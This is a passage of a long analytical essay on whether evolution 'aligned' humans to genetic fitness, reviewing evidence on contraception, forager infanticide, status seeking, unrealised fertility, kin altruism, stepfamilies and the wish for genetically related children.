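Sex with contraception is a different kind of case, because the stimulus stays the same and only its consequence changes. Quillette's *Sage of Sex and Psyche* (2025), an essay in memory of Symons, points out that contraception isn't a turn-off. If sexual desire tracked fitness, people would lose interest when they learned that sex couldn't lead to a child, so this is strong evidence that it doesn't.

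Contraceptive use is weaker evidence about how many descendants people leave, because some women, probably including many in the Ethiopian villages, use contraception to space births, which can protect the children they already have. Contraception lowers a couple's fitness when they use it to stop at two children although they could have had a healthy third. In that case, we need to explain why they wanted to stop.

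### Family limitation before the pill

Sotala replies to Yudkowsky that foragers limited their families by infanticide long before modern contraception, citing the Ache, the Tapirapé and the Ayoreo. The Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Ache fathers supplied much of the food and mothers had to watch small children constantly in a dangerous forest, so every child was a heavy burden. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed each family three children and abandoned any others in the jungle. Ayoreo women commonly had several brief affairs before settling down with one man, and often buried the babies born from those affairs.

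Sotala concludes from this that selection favoured at least three separate desires: for sex, for having children, and for protecting and caring for them. Sexual desire alone was never enough to produce descendants, because a human baby dies if nobody looks after it, so adults also had to want to keep the child. Modern contraception frustrates none of these desires, since couples who want children can still have them, and most people still want children. On his account, people still weigh children against their other desires, as foragers did.

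He is right that sex was never the whole mechanism. But infanticide can increase the number of children who survive, so it doesn't show that foragers gave up fitness for other things. Suppose a mother has a one-year-old with a 70 per cent chance of growing up, and then has another baby. If she tries to feed and carry both, each has a 30 per cent chance, and she can expect 0.6 surviving children. If she keeps only the older one, she can expect 0.7, and she can conceive again sooner. An Ayoreo woman without a husband to help her may have faced similar odds. In a rich country, a third child would almost certainly survive and wouldn't endanger the other two, so a mother who weighs the decision as a forager did and stops at two ends up with fewer descendants.

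The forum user leogao answers Sotala in much the same way. He agrees that people still have the drives that selection favoured, and says he has never heard anyone claim that a new drive, such as one for making art, suddenly appeared. In his view, those drives reliably led people to survive and reproduce in the past, but their effects on reproduction have since changed, perhaps drastically. He also points out that taboos worked against infanticide, and he would bet that foragers more than replaced themselves. Sotala accepts the general point that a behaviour carries on regardless of why it evolved, but rejects the stronger claim that people now behave completely at odds with how they behaved before. He thinks it matters more that most people still want children than that birth rates have fallen fairly recently.

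The history of birth rates supports Sotala's view of contraception over Yudkowsky's, but it supports Yudkowsky's view of the break. People were having small families before modern contraceptives made that easier. Most of the Swedes whom Goodman and colleagues traced had finished having their small families before the pill became available in the 1960s.

### Is status an exception?

Sexual attraction and the craving for sugar respond to things people can see or taste. The desire for social status is harder to explain as a response to a simple cue, because the signs of status differ so much between societies. Eli Tyre (2024), in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, argues that selection instilled status as a lasting goal anyway. People recognise it in money, technical skill, scientific citations or military success, and some spend decades pursuing prestige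 in careers that had no equivalent among their ancestors.

Tyre contrasts the desire for status with male sexual preferences, which he describes as tastes for visible features that used to indicate health and fertility. A heterosexual man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't usually stop finding her attractive. Status seems to work differently, since Tyre can't list any fixed set of sights or sounds that people want regardless of whether they bring prestige. He takes this difference as a reason to doubt the usual story that evolution failed to align humans.

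Readers disputed whether status is a single goal. Many people work hard to improve a video game character or feel attached to a distant star such as Taylor Swift, though this does little for their standing among the people around them. A defender of Tyre replied that the goal is status among humans in general, and that a reputation on an internet forum counts as much as any other. This makes the goal so broad that it is hard to say what would count against it. Another reader noted that someone who spends an evening with friends can be said to seek status among them, and someone who spends it at work can be said to seek promotion, so the idea can explain either choice afterwards but can't predict which one a person will make.

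Tyre himself raised a related worry, that he might be drawing the target around where the arrow landed. If humans had evolved slightly different social desires, we would probably have called whatever those desires led people to pursue "status". One reader observed that grooming is a sign of status in some other primates, but that learning this had not made him try to get groomed. If we call something status because people want it, it isn't surprising that human desires fit it well.

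He later called his post badly written and restated the argument. He agreed that evolution did not give people the single goal of inclusive genetic fitness, but he disputed one explanation for this, that selection can only instil desires for things close to the senses and so could never have produced a desire for something as abstract as fitness. He argued that the desire for status suggests selection can sometimes produce an abstract goal, which people then use their general intelligence to pursue. Another commenter pointed out that the evidence on status shows people can be motivated by what they understand about the world and can make long-term plans, but doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim that human motives are fragmented and don't match any precise target.

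Byrnes thinks the underlying reward, which he calls Approval Reward, is simpler than status. In the central case, a person notices that someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good or bad while thinking about or dealing with them. The reward begins with face-to-face contact and spreads to similar situations, such as praise from strangers online. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner without any idea connecting the two desires. An observer would say he wants status, but he may only want particular things that he imagines would make people like him.

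If Byrnes is right, status fits the argument of Tooby and Cosmides quite well. A person can see approval on somebody's face within seconds, so approval can guide behaviour in a way that a difference in fitness decades later can't. Byrnes thinks this mechanism works for certain social goals because a brain represents "I am happy" and "you are happy" with partly the same concept, and that nothing similar would work for inclusive genetic fitness. Approval can also come without status. He mentions that people might become addicted to flattering digital friends, whose approval would bring them no standing among humans. Such flattery would be a supernormal stimulus.

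Status also no longer brings many descendants, at least where wealth is a fair measure of it. Nettle and Pollet found only a weak link between men's wealth and their number of children in industrial societies. People still pursue status, even though it now does much less to increase reproduction. Status is therefore another proxy for fitness, though an unusually flexible one.

Even with Tyre's argument, those who think selection could not have done better need to explain why people did not evolve a desire for as many living grandchildren as possible. Nobody can perceive their own relative fitness, but a grandmother can count her grandchildren, and this desire would be no more abstract than a desire for prestige. In modern conditions, it would have matched fitness much more closely than the desires people have. But before people could reliably choose how many children to have, it might have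 changed their behaviour very little, because sexual desire and love of their children already led them to do most of what it would have required.

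## Do people have fewer children than they want?

Someone who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would want a large family, but when pollsters ask people how many children they would like, the most common answer is two. For *The real fertility crisis* (2025), the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) and the polling company YouGov surveyed 14,000 adults in 14 countries, including South Korea, where birth rates are extremely low, and Nigeria, where they are high. Two was the number people most often wanted, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *State of World Population 2025* (2025). UNFPA's *Demographic Futures Survey* (2026) covered more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories, and two was the most common ideal in five of seven regional groupings.

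Many people end up with fewer children than they wanted. TekhneMakre holds that the reason for a shortfall matters. If so, a couple who wanted a second child and couldn't have one should count differently from a couple who wanted only one.

### Ideals, desires, intentions and births

Demographers distinguish between ideal, desired, intended and achieved family size. An ideal is the number of children a person would choose if nothing stood in the way. A desire is closer to the person's circumstances, and interviewers usually measure it by asking whether someone wants a child, or another child. An intention adds a plan to act on the desire. Achieved family size is the number of children a person has had by the end of their fertile years, which researchers usually measure when women are in their forties.

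In *The meaning and measurement of unrealised fertility*, Broussard (2026) explains how each kind of question can mislead. The two-child ideal is nearly universal among women in Europe and the United States, so a woman who answers "two" may be describing a normal family rather than the one she wants. Ideals also change, and in one American study almost a third of women gave a different ideal after three years. People tend to raise their ideal as they have more children, which hides some unplanned births. Intentions become useless for measuring a shortfall late in life, because a woman of 46 with one child has usually stopped planning a second, even if she once wanted one.

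Broussard compared four measures in a representative survey of American women in their forties.

| Measure of falling short | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Had fewer than two children, after an ideal of two or more in their early twenties | 22.4% |
| Want a baby, or another one | 16.0% |
| Would be bothered "some" or "a great deal" by having no more children | 8.1% |
| Intend to have a baby, or another one | 3.5% |

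The first figure is less direct than the others because the survey did not follow the same women over time. Broussard instead compared the ideals of women aged 20 to 24 in 1995 with the family sizes of other women from the same generation about 20 years later.

The answers also suggest that many of these wishes were mild. Only 30.5 per cent of the women who wanted another baby said that not having one would bother them some or a great deal, as did 42.2 per cent of those who intended to have one.

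### How large is the gap?

The most reliable way to measure the gap for a whole country is to compare how many children women planned to have when they were young with how many their generation later had. *Unrealized fertility in demography* (Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway, 2025) describes a study by Beaujouan and Berghammer that did this for 19 European countries and the United States, using the plans of women aged 20 to 24 in the 1990s and the number of children their generation had by about age 40. In every country, women had fewer children on average than they had planned. The gap exceeded 0.6 children per woman in Italy, Spain and Greece, but was smaller in France, Britain and the United States.

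The table sets their Austrian figures beside earlier national studies of the same kind.

| Country | Women born | Intended in early twenties | Had by their forties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Early 1970s | 1.95 | 1.67 | 0.28 |
| United States | 1957–64 | 2.22 | 1.97 | 0.25 |
| Britain | 1957–59 | 2.25 | About 2.0 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Norway | 1953–57 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

These figures describe women now in their fifties or older. Nobody can yet calculate the final gap for people in their twenties, because most of them have not finished having children.

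In the American generation in the table, 35 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men had fewer children than they had intended as young adults. The average shortfall was only 0.25 children because others had more than they had intended.

Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway also compared 24 countries by the share of women aged 45 to 49 who had fewer children than they would have chosen. The share was over 40 per cent in three quarters of the countries. It was almost 60 per cent both in Hong Kong, where women have less than one child on average, and in Gabon, where they have 3.6. In Nepal it was under 10 per cent.

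These shares are so high partly because the question encourages people to ignore every constraint. An earlier study by Casterline and Han found that 45 per cent of women in their mid-to-late forties in sub-Saharan Africa had fewer children than their chosen number, but only 18 per cent said they wanted another. The 18 per cent figure may be too low, since a woman who knows she is unlikely to conceive may stop wanting another child.

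UNFPA reported that 40 per cent of people over 50 in its 2025 survey did not have the number of children they had wanted, including those who had more. According to Radio Nigeria's *UN Warns of Global Fertility Crisis*, 31 per cent had fewer. Among people still young enough to have children, only 11 per cent expected to have fewer than they wanted, and 7 per cent expected more. Young people may face fewer obstacles than their elders did, but more likely they underestimate them, as the Europeans in the 1990s seem to have done.

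### Why do people fall short?

The causes overlap too much for anyone to divide the gap neatly between them. A woman who meets a partner at 37, tries for two children and can conceive only one has fewer children than she wanted because of her late start, her fertility and the earlier lack of a partner.

Finding a partner is a common difficulty. DevelopmentAid's *Young people value partnership and parenthood but barriers block their dreams* (2026) reports that almost 80 per cent of the young adults in UNFPA's larger survey considered having a partner an important condition for becoming a parent. About a quarter of those aged 25 to 39 wanted a partner but were single and not dating. People who have a partner can also end up with fewer children than they want because their partner wants fewer.

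People who postpone having a child may later find that they can't conceive. In the 2025 survey, nearly one person in four had at some time been unable to have a child when they wanted one, though some of them probably had one later. Infertility also affects people who don't postpone. Of the American women in Broussard's sample, 6.7 per cent were sterile for reasons other than surgery. Women who were sterile for any reason, including surgery, were more likely than other women to want another baby (18.8 against 13.4 per cent).

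Money is the obstacle people mention most. UN News' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025) reports that 39 per cent of respondents cited financial limits, 21 per cent job insecurity and 19 per cent fear about the future. Unequal housework was a factor for 13 per cent of women and 8 per cent of men. In the larger survey, 57 per cent named economic and housing problems as the biggest barriers to marriage or living with a partner.

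These percentages don't measure how many births each obstacle prevented. More people cited money than said they had, or expected to have, fewer children than they wanted, so some people without a shortfall must have cited it too. Lack of money also can't easily explain why highly educated women, who usually earn more, have the largest gaps in most countries. In Spain and Switzerland, the gap was about 0.9 children for highly educated women and 0.3 for the least educated.

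One explanation, from Kaplan's theory of parental investment, is that educated parents expect to spend far more on each child. Another is that women with demanding careers lose more by having children where childcare is scarce. In Norway, where most mothers work and childcare is widely available, highly educated women had about as many children as other women. Spéder and Bálint, in *Heterogeneity in realization of short-term fertility intentions across Europe*, found that people were more likely to have the children they planned to have soon where jobs were stable, inflation was low and the welfare state was strong. They also found that cultural attitudes mattered, so better policies alone may not close the gap.

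Some people change their minds. Young adults who say they intend to have two children may be picturing a typical family rather than making a plan. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway cite interviews in Brazil in which people with fewer children than they had once wanted did not seem to feel this was a great loss. But someone may also stop wanting a second child because they can't find a partner or a flat. Surveys can't easily distinguish this from a free change of mind, because in both cases the person ends up saying they want only one.

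### How many people want no children?

Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any, and concludes that the other 78 per cent either had children or wanted them. He doesn't say which country the study covered or how old the people were. The 78 per cent may also include people who were undecided.

In several countries, far more women remain childless than planned to. In Austria, 5.8 per cent of women in their early twenties intended to have no children, but 19.9 per cent of their generation had none. In Spain and Italy, about 22 per cent of women remained childless, although about 2 per cent had intended to. Broussard estimates that 13.5 per cent of American women of the same generation had no children, although in their early twenties they had wanted at least one.

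In UNFPA's larger survey, 79 per cent of childless men and 72 per cent of childless women aged 35 to 39 still wanted to become parents. If one woman in five is childless at that age, about 6 per cent of all women that age (0.2 × 0.28) are childless and don't say they want a child. The survey covered people with internet access in 73 countries, so the 6 per cent share could be much higher in a particular rich country.

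Sotala's figure of 22 per cent therefore shouldn't be applied to people in general, but his broader point still holds. Most people want children, and most childless people in the European data had not planned to be childless.

### More children than people want

Some people have more children than they want, and this is most common where birth rates are high. Demographers distinguish an unwanted birth, when the mother wants no more children, from a mistimed one, which comes earlier than she wanted. UNFPA writes that roughly half of all pregnancies are unintended. About one woman in ten can't decide whether to use contraception, and about one in four can't refuse sex. UNFPA (2025) found that one in three adults in its 14 countries had experienced an unintended pregnancy. Population Connection's *The “real fertility crisis”*, a response by an advocacy group, criticizes press coverage of the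 survey for neglecting these violations of women's rights in favour of people who have fewer children than they want.

Unwanted births can be common in a country where many women also have fewer children than they want. Suppose ten women each want four children, and four of them have six, two have four, and four have three. They average 4.4 children, more than they wanted, but 40 per cent have fewer than they wanted. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway report that both problems are widespread in sub-Saharan Africa, including in places where women on average have more children than they want.

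In evolutionary terms, an unwanted child who grows up counts as much as a wanted one. Unwanted births show that sexual desire can still give a woman more children than she wants, at least where she can't control her fertility. Better contraception removes this effect, so family size depends more on how many children people want.

Unplanned births also narrow the gap between wanted and actual family size in some richer countries. The United States has one of the smallest gaps in Beaujouan and Berghammer's study, and they suggest this is partly because many Americans, such as teenage mothers, have more children than they intended. If Americans could prevent every unintended birth, their average family size would fall further below what they say they want.

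### If everyone had the number they wanted

Austrian women born in the early 1970s intended to have 1.95 children on average but had 1.67. If they had had as many as they intended, the next generation would have been about 93 per cent as large as theirs instead of 80 per cent. In 2011, women aged 15 to 24 in the European Union intended to have 2.1 children on average, which is replacement level. If young people's intentions are taken at face value, helping people to have the children they want could therefore bring many countries close to replacement level.

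Having all the children they planned would not bring people close to the number they could raise. Hutterite women had about ten children each, 8.3 more than the Austrian women. The Austrians had planned only 0.28 more children each than they had, which is about 3 per cent of that difference. Even in southern Europe, where the gap between plans and births is widest, people fall short of ten children mostly because they plan to have fewer.

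The number of children people want also depends on their circumstances. A woman who says she wants two children already takes for granted what housing costs, how long children stay at school and how many children her friends have. In a society with different customs she might want four, and women in Gabon evidently do want more children than most Europeans. But European parents can now raise more children than their ancestors could, so someone who wanted fitness itself would want a larger family, however many children the neighbours had.

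The reasons people give for wanting children also help explain why they stop at two. In UNFPA's larger survey, the most common reason was the joy and happiness children bring. Parents may get most of that joy from their first two children, even though a sixth child would add as much to their fitness as the first.

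## Do people favour relatives as inclusive fitness predicts?

A couple who stop at two children can still increase their inclusive fitness by helping relatives raise more children. People spend a lot of time and money on siblings, nieces and grandchildren, so counting only their own children could make them look further from maximising inclusive fitness than they are.

### What the theory predicts

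Other things being equal, Hamilton's rule predicts that people will give up more for closer relatives. But the costs and benefits of help vary. A gift to a sister of 25 may help her to have another child, while the same gift to a mother of 70 can't, although both have a relatedness of one half. The rule therefore predicts that bequests will go mainly to younger relatives, who can still use the wealth to have and raise children.

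The rule also applies to harm. Suppose a man could raise one more child by seizing a field, and its owner would then raise three fewer. If the owner is his full brother, the man gains 1 and loses 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so selection works against the theft. If the owner is a stranger, only the risk of revenge or punishment counts against it. Selection should therefore have made people more reluctant to harm relatives than to harm others.

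People can favour relatives without knowing what relatedness is. A reed warbler feeds any chick that begs in its nest, even a cuckoo chick several times its own size. The chicks are usually its own, so its behaviour usually fits Hamilton's rule. Favouring close relatives is therefore weak evidence that people care about relatedness itself. Better evidence comes from cases in which someone seems to be a relative but isn't, or the reverse.

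### Pain, travel and wills

Many studies have asked people whom they would help in imaginary emergencies, but people don't always do what they say. Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, tested how much pain volunteers would bear to earn money for relatives. They asked 24 Oxford students to sit against a wall as if on a chair, a position that becomes much more painful after about 100 seconds. On different days, the students did this for themselves, for a parent or sibling, for a relative such as an aunt or nephew, and for a cousin. The researchers paid the beneficiary 40 pence for every 20 seconds the student held the position, so three minutes earned £3.60. The relatives did not live with the students, so the students were unlikely to share the money.

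The students held the position longest for themselves, and longer for parents and siblings than for aunts and nephews. They made no less effort for cousins than for aunts and nephews, although cousins are half as closely related. In a second experiment, with 40 London students, Madsen and colleagues added a best friend and a children's charity. The students again made less effort for more distant relatives, but they made about as much for parents and siblings as for themselves. Zulu volunteers in South Africa also made more effort for closer relatives.

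Under Hamilton's rule, people should stop holding the position when the harm to them of another 20 seconds would exceed the benefit to the relative multiplied by relatedness. This doesn't mean they will hold it half as long for someone half as closely related. Suppose that each 20 seconds does twice as much harm as the 20 seconds before. Halving relatedness then makes people stop 20 seconds earlier, so someone who lasted 160 seconds for themselves would last 140 for a sister, 120 for a niece and 100 for a cousin. They would not hold the position at all for a charity. The students did, so other things affected their effort as well as kinship, which clearly had an effect.

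Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013) found in *Going That Extra Mile* that people also travel further to see close relatives than distant ones. Emotional closeness explained the difference among distant relatives, but people travelled further for parents, children and siblings than closeness alone would predict.

Wills involve much larger sums. Smith, Kish and Crawford (1987) analysed how people in Canada had divided their estates. On average, children received 38.6 per cent, siblings 7.9 per cent, grandchildren 5.1 per cent, and nieces and nephews 3.2 per cent. Spouses received about 37 per cent. They are not usually blood relatives, but a widow often passes money on to the couple's children.

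Children and siblings are equally related to the person who died, yet children received about five times as much. Inclusive fitness can explain this, because a dead person's children are usually young enough to have children of their own and the siblings often aren't. But Webster (2004) points out in *Human Kin Investment as a Function of Genetic Relatedness and Lineage* that the analysis did not control for age, and that customs also influence whom people name in their wills. People may leave more to their children because others expect them to.

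### Stepfathers in Albuquerque

Stepfamilies allow a sharper test, because a man may live for years with a child who is not related to him. *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 1999) draws on long interviews with about 1,325 men recruited at Albuquerque's driving-licence office between 1990 and 1993. The men reported what they had done for each child they had helped to raise.

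| | Own child, current partner | Own child, former partner | Stepchild, current partner | Stepchild, former partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went to college | 61% | 43% | 39% | 13% |
| Received money from him, if at college | 75% | 55% | 52% | 29% |
| His spending in the past year, ages 0–17 | $2,570 | $1,888 | $1,861 | $156 |
| His spending in the past year, ages 18–24 | $4,293 | $1,535 | $1,828 | $483 |
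| Hours a week with him, ages 5–12 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 16.2 | Too few cases |

The men did most for their own children by their current partner. But they spent about as much on a current partner's children by another man as on their own children by a former partner. Spending on the latter two groups remained statistically indistinguishable when Anderson and colleagues adjusted for the men's income, the parents' education and other differences.

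The researchers attribute this to what they call relationship effort. A man who looks after his partner's children makes it more likely that she will stay with him. This gives him a reason to care for a stepchild, but the reason ends when the relationship does. The effort may lead to children of his own, but they note that men also make it for partners past childbearing age. They think companionship and shared work matter too.

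The best test of relatedness in the table compares men's spending on their own children by former partners with their spending on former stepchildren, because men have no relationship to protect with a former partner. The men spent twelve times as much on their own children under 18 as on former stepchildren of that age. But the sample included only 24 former stepchildren under 18, and courts can force fathers to pay child support.

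*Men's financial expenditures on children* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 2001) reports that men who had both their own children and stepchildren with their current partner invested similarly in both. Inclusive fitness alone would not predict this. The men may have wanted to avoid conflict at home, or men who enjoy looking after children may be more likely to become stepfathers.

### Are stepchildren in more danger?

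The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson have argued since the 1980s that stepchildren face a much higher risk of abuse and killing, which they call the Cinderella effect. In their 1988 book *Homicide*, they estimated that American children living with a substitute parent were about 100 times as likely to die from abuse as children living with both genetic parents. They think this is because step-parents feel, on average, less of the parental love that restrains anger, and they don't claim that people evolved to kill stepchildren.

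Critics such as the philosopher David Buller replied that officials may be quicker to record an injury as abuse when there is a stepfather in the house. Poverty could also make both abuse and family breakdown more likely, but it can't easily explain why, in some studies, stepchildren do worse than their half-siblings in the same home.

In 2000, Hans Temrin and colleagues reported that step-parents in Sweden were not more likely than genetic parents to kill children. Daly and Wilson objected that the study had not properly allowed for the children's ages. Parents who kill usually kill very young children, and few very young children have a step-parent, so a comparison that ignores age can hide a higher risk from step-parents.

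| | Children | Killings by a parent or step-parent | Killings per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5, both genetic parents | 990,000 | 99 | 100 |
| Under 5, with a step-parent | 10,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 5 to 14, both genetic parents | 1,800,000 | 18 | 10 |
| 5 to 14, with a step-parent | 200,000 | 10 | 50 |

At each age, children with a step-parent are five times as likely to be killed as other children. If we ignore age, the risk seems to be only 1.7 times as high, since 15 killings among 210,000 stepchildren is 71 per million, compared with 42 per million for other children.

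Daly and Wilson's objection is sound, and the Swedish figures don't refute the Cinderella effect. The size of the effect is much less certain, because killings by step-parents are rare and a few cases can change an estimate greatly. Researchers have also found populations in which stepchildren do no worse than other children. The vast majority of step-parents never seriously harm a child, so the effect is better evidence of rare failures of restraint than of how people usually treat children who aren't their own.

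### Who keeps children alive?

Helping relatives raises inclusive fitness only if they have more surviving descendants as a result. Sear and Mace's *Who keeps children alive?* (2008) reviewed studies of 45 populations, most with little or no modern medicine, to see whether children were more likely to survive when particular relatives were alive or present. In every study that looked at several kinds of relative, at least one besides the mother improved children's survival.

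Mothers mattered most to children's survival. In nineteenth-century Sweden, only 1.6 per cent of babies whose mothers died giving birth to them survived. By the age of two, children were much more likely to survive losing their mother, so someone else must have been feeding and looking after them. Maternal grandmothers improved children's survival in 9 of 13 studies, paternal grandmothers in 9 of 17, and older siblings in 5 of 6. But fathers made no difference in 15 of 22 studies, although a father is twice as closely related to a child as a grandmother is.

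This isn't necessarily a problem for inclusive fitness theory, which takes into account costs and benefits as well as relatedness. A grandmother past menopause gives up no births of her own by helping, while a man may gain more children by finding another wife. Fathers may also be easier to replace. In the Gambian villages that Sear and Mace studied, about 40 per cent of widows married their dead husband's brother. The studies also don't show that fathers do little, since many covered only children under five, and fathers may matter more later.

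Maternal grandmothers' certainty that their daughter's child is their grandchild probably explains little of why they help more than paternal grandmothers. If 5 per cent of children have a different father from the one everybody assumes, a paternal grandmother's average relatedness to her son's children falls only from 0.25 to about 0.24. Other differences, such as the paternal grandmother's greater age or where she lives, probably matter more. In Ethiopia, maternal grandmothers did heavy housework for their daughters, while paternal grandmothers were more likely to help with farm work and could share in the harvest.

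Children and grandmothers could both survive longer in healthy families, even if the grandmothers didn't help. But Sear and Mace point out that grandfathers should then also seem to help, and they rarely do. The results also vary from place to place. In *Kin and Child Survival in Rural Malawi*, Sear (2008) studied a society that traces descent through mothers and found little evidence that the mother's relatives benefited children, although they usually lived nearby.

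### Adoption

In 1976, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that widespread adoption in the Pacific islands disproved the idea that people favour genetic relatives. In a 1980 reply, Joan Silk found that most adopters were close relatives of the child. Children also tended to move from large families to people with few or no children, who could look after them more easily. These findings fit inclusive fitness theory, which predicts that people are more likely to raise a relative's child than a stranger's.

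Whom people help still depends greatly on custom. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Stepfamilies, adoption and other forms of the family in hunter-gatherers*, report that almost all children in the Andaman Islands expect to be adopted by the age of nine or ten, while the Vedda of Sri Lanka have no custom of adoption. The Ache sometimes killed orphans so that they would accompany a dead adult. McNamara and Henrich (2016) discuss the view that kinship norms affect whom people help partly independently of genetics, by classing some people as the same kind of relative whether or not they share recent ancestors.

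Adoption in rich countries is harder to explain by kinship. According to Hewlett and colleagues, 2 to 4 per cent of American families have an adopted child. Slightly more than half of the adoptions are by step-parents or relatives, and the rest are by people with no genetic tie to the child. Adoptive parents are on average richer and better educated than other Americans, and their children usually do better after adoption. The unrelated parents spend years and a great deal of money raising someone else's descendants, and many had no earlier tie to the child's mother that could explain it.

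### How people recognise their relatives

Until recently, nobody could test DNA, so people could favour relatives only by relying on signs of kinship. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) investigated two of these signs. They asked several hundred people about each of their siblings, including how many favours they had done for that sibling and how disgusted they would feel at the idea of sex with them.

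Someone who has seen their mother nursing a newborn has good evidence that the baby is their sibling. Older siblings who had seen this tended to be more generous and more sexually averse toward the younger sibling, regardless of how long the two had lived together. A younger child can't have seen an older sibling as a newborn, and for younger siblings, generosity and sexual aversion increased with the number of years the two had shared a home as children.

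These signs can mislead people. Suppose that among our ancestors 90 per cent of the children who grew up together were full siblings and the rest were unrelated. Their average relatedness would have been 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so treating them all as siblings would usually have worked well. In a kibbutz children's house, the average was about zero, but the children still grew up together. In the 1970s, Joseph Shepher examined nearly 2,800 marriages of people raised in kibbutzim and found none between people who had spent their first six years in the same group without a break. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel later found that kibbutz members were also more generous towards peers they had lived with for longer, although everyone involved knew that the peers weren't siblings.

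In Taiwan, some families adopted a baby girl and raised her as a future wife for their son, partly to make sure they would have grandchildren. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children than other couples and divorced more often. Growing up together seems to have made them feel like brother and sister, which worked against the parents' aim of having grandchildren.

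People's beliefs about who is related to them also matter. According to *Confidence of paternity, divorce, and investment in children by Albuquerque men* (2007), men who doubted that a child was theirs spent less time with the child in groups and were less involved in the child's education, but they spent just as much time alone with the child. Doubting paternity also means distrusting the mother, so some of the men may have been reacting to a bad relationship with her.

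### A close proxy or a partial value?

The evidence fits the claim that people value particular individuals, whom they usually come to love by living with them or caring for them, and most of whom have usually been relatives. This is narrower than the claim that humans partially value inclusive fitness, which some people might make because humans value their relatives for their own sake.

In 1994, a clinic in Cannes accidentally swapped two newborn girls. Tests revealed the mistake ten years later, and both families kept the daughter they had raised. Some other families in this position have exchanged the children, so genetic relatedness matters to some people once they know about it. But if parents loved children for their genetic relatedness, the families in Cannes should have wanted to swap.

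People also care about many who are neither relatives nor substitutes for relatives. *Putting a premium on altruism* describes firm evidence that people give less as social distance grows, but notes that few of the experiments have examined kinship. Friends can return a favour, so selection may have favoured generosity towards them. This explains less convincingly why several hundred Americans a year give a kidney to a stranger, or why people spend billions of dollars on pets. Dogs have large eyes and need looking after, and people seem to respond to them partly as they would to a child.

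The benefit to relatives has also changed. In the populations that Sear and Mace reviewed, a grandmother who kept one more grandchild alive added the equivalent of half a child to her inclusive fitness, because her relatedness to the grandchild's parent is one half. In Sweden, richer descendants did not have more children. If the same is true in Albuquerque, a father there who paid for his daughter's college course probably did not increase his inclusive fitness.

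Love of relatives therefore still predicts whom people help, but that help no longer reliably spreads their genes. Where children often die, love of relatives is a close proxy for fitness because the help it motivates also tends to spread the helper's genes. In rich countries, people help relatives mostly to improve their lives, and few would think the help wasted if it produced no additional nieces or grandchildren.

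## Do people want children who carry their own genes?

Couples who go through years of fertility treatment rather than adopt seem to want more than a child to love. If they want a child who carries their genes, they may value something close to fitness. But a genetic child also tends to look like its parents, usually grows in its mother's body and belongs equally to both partners. People could want any of these without caring how many copies of their genes exist.

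### What treatment figures can show

About one in ten heterosexual couples who try to conceive have difficulty. *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women* (Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues, 2017) reports that European clinics used donated eggs or sperm in fewer than one in ten treatment cycles in 2011. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, often costs as much as adoption or more. Even so, more than 85,000 American women a year were having IVF when the philosopher Tina Rulli published *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child* (2014).

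These old figures don't show how many people would refuse a child without their genes. Many couples can conceive with their own eggs and sperm if they get help, so they never have to choose. Donors are scarce, partly because of the law. Germany banned egg donation in 1990, France forbids clinics to pay donors, and many countries are ending donors' anonymity, which may deter some people from donating. Adoption can be slow and expensive. People who want a baby may wait a long time, and older children may have suffered neglect or abuse. IVF also usually lets the woman be pregnant, so couples who choose it over adoption may want the pregnancy more than the genes.

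The choice between a woman's own eggs and a donor's is more informative, because she can be pregnant either way. But Kirkman-Brown and Martins (2020), in *'Genes versus children'*, argue that clinics usually begin by offering to help couples have "their own child". Couples with poor prospects may then go through repeated failed cycles without properly considering donation or adoption, which might be more likely to give them a child. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for patient-centered fertility treatment*, one couple ruled out using other people's eggs and sperm, while others would consider it if their own failed. Repeated treatment can therefore reflect a strong wish for a genetic child or just the order in which doctors present the options.

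### Why infertile people want a genetic child

Hendriks and colleagues sent questionnaires to 201 heterosexual couples within a month of their first visit to one of two Belgian fertility clinics. About half of the people replied, 104 women and 91 men. Almost all (98 per cent) preferred a child who was genetically theirs. About a third wanted only a genetic child, and about another third didn't think they would want any other kind. The rest would consider a non-genetic child or didn't mind.

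Both men and women cared more about their partner's genetic tie to the child than about their own. This preference has no obvious benefit for their own fitness. Suppose that each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of producing a child with a woman's own eggs and a 40 per cent chance with a donor's. Her partner would be the genetic father either way, so a man who valued only his own fitness would press for the donor's eggs, which would give him eight times as many children per attempt on average. Yet 77 per cent of the men said they wanted only a child who was genetically their partner's, or didn't think they would want any other.

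Hendriks and colleagues suggest that people may want to make sure their partner stays committed to the family, which could also serve their own fitness. People may also overestimate how much a genetic tie to the child matters to their partner. About 95 per cent of the respondents had no reason to think they couldn't have a genetic child, so few had actually faced the choice.

The researchers also asked about 30 reasons for wanting a genetic child and grouped them into 11 categories. The table shows seven of the categories, on a scale where 0 means "not important", 3.3 "somewhat important" and 10 "of the utmost importance".

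| Category of reasons | Average importance | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| To experience a natural process | 6.1 | Conceiving through sex; a child who represents the couple's union |
| To ensure sovereignty | 4.4 | No legal doubt about who the parents are; no interference from a donor |
| To protect the relationship | 4.3 | No friction because only one partner is the genetic parent |
| To procreate my genes | 3.5 | Carrying on genes and bloodline; recognising oneself in the child |
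| To bond with the child | 3.5 | Expecting to feel closer to a genetic child |
| To ensure the child's well-being | 3.3 | The child should know its genetic parents |
| To prevent social stigma | 1.0 | Avoiding the stigma of raising a child who isn't genetically one's own |

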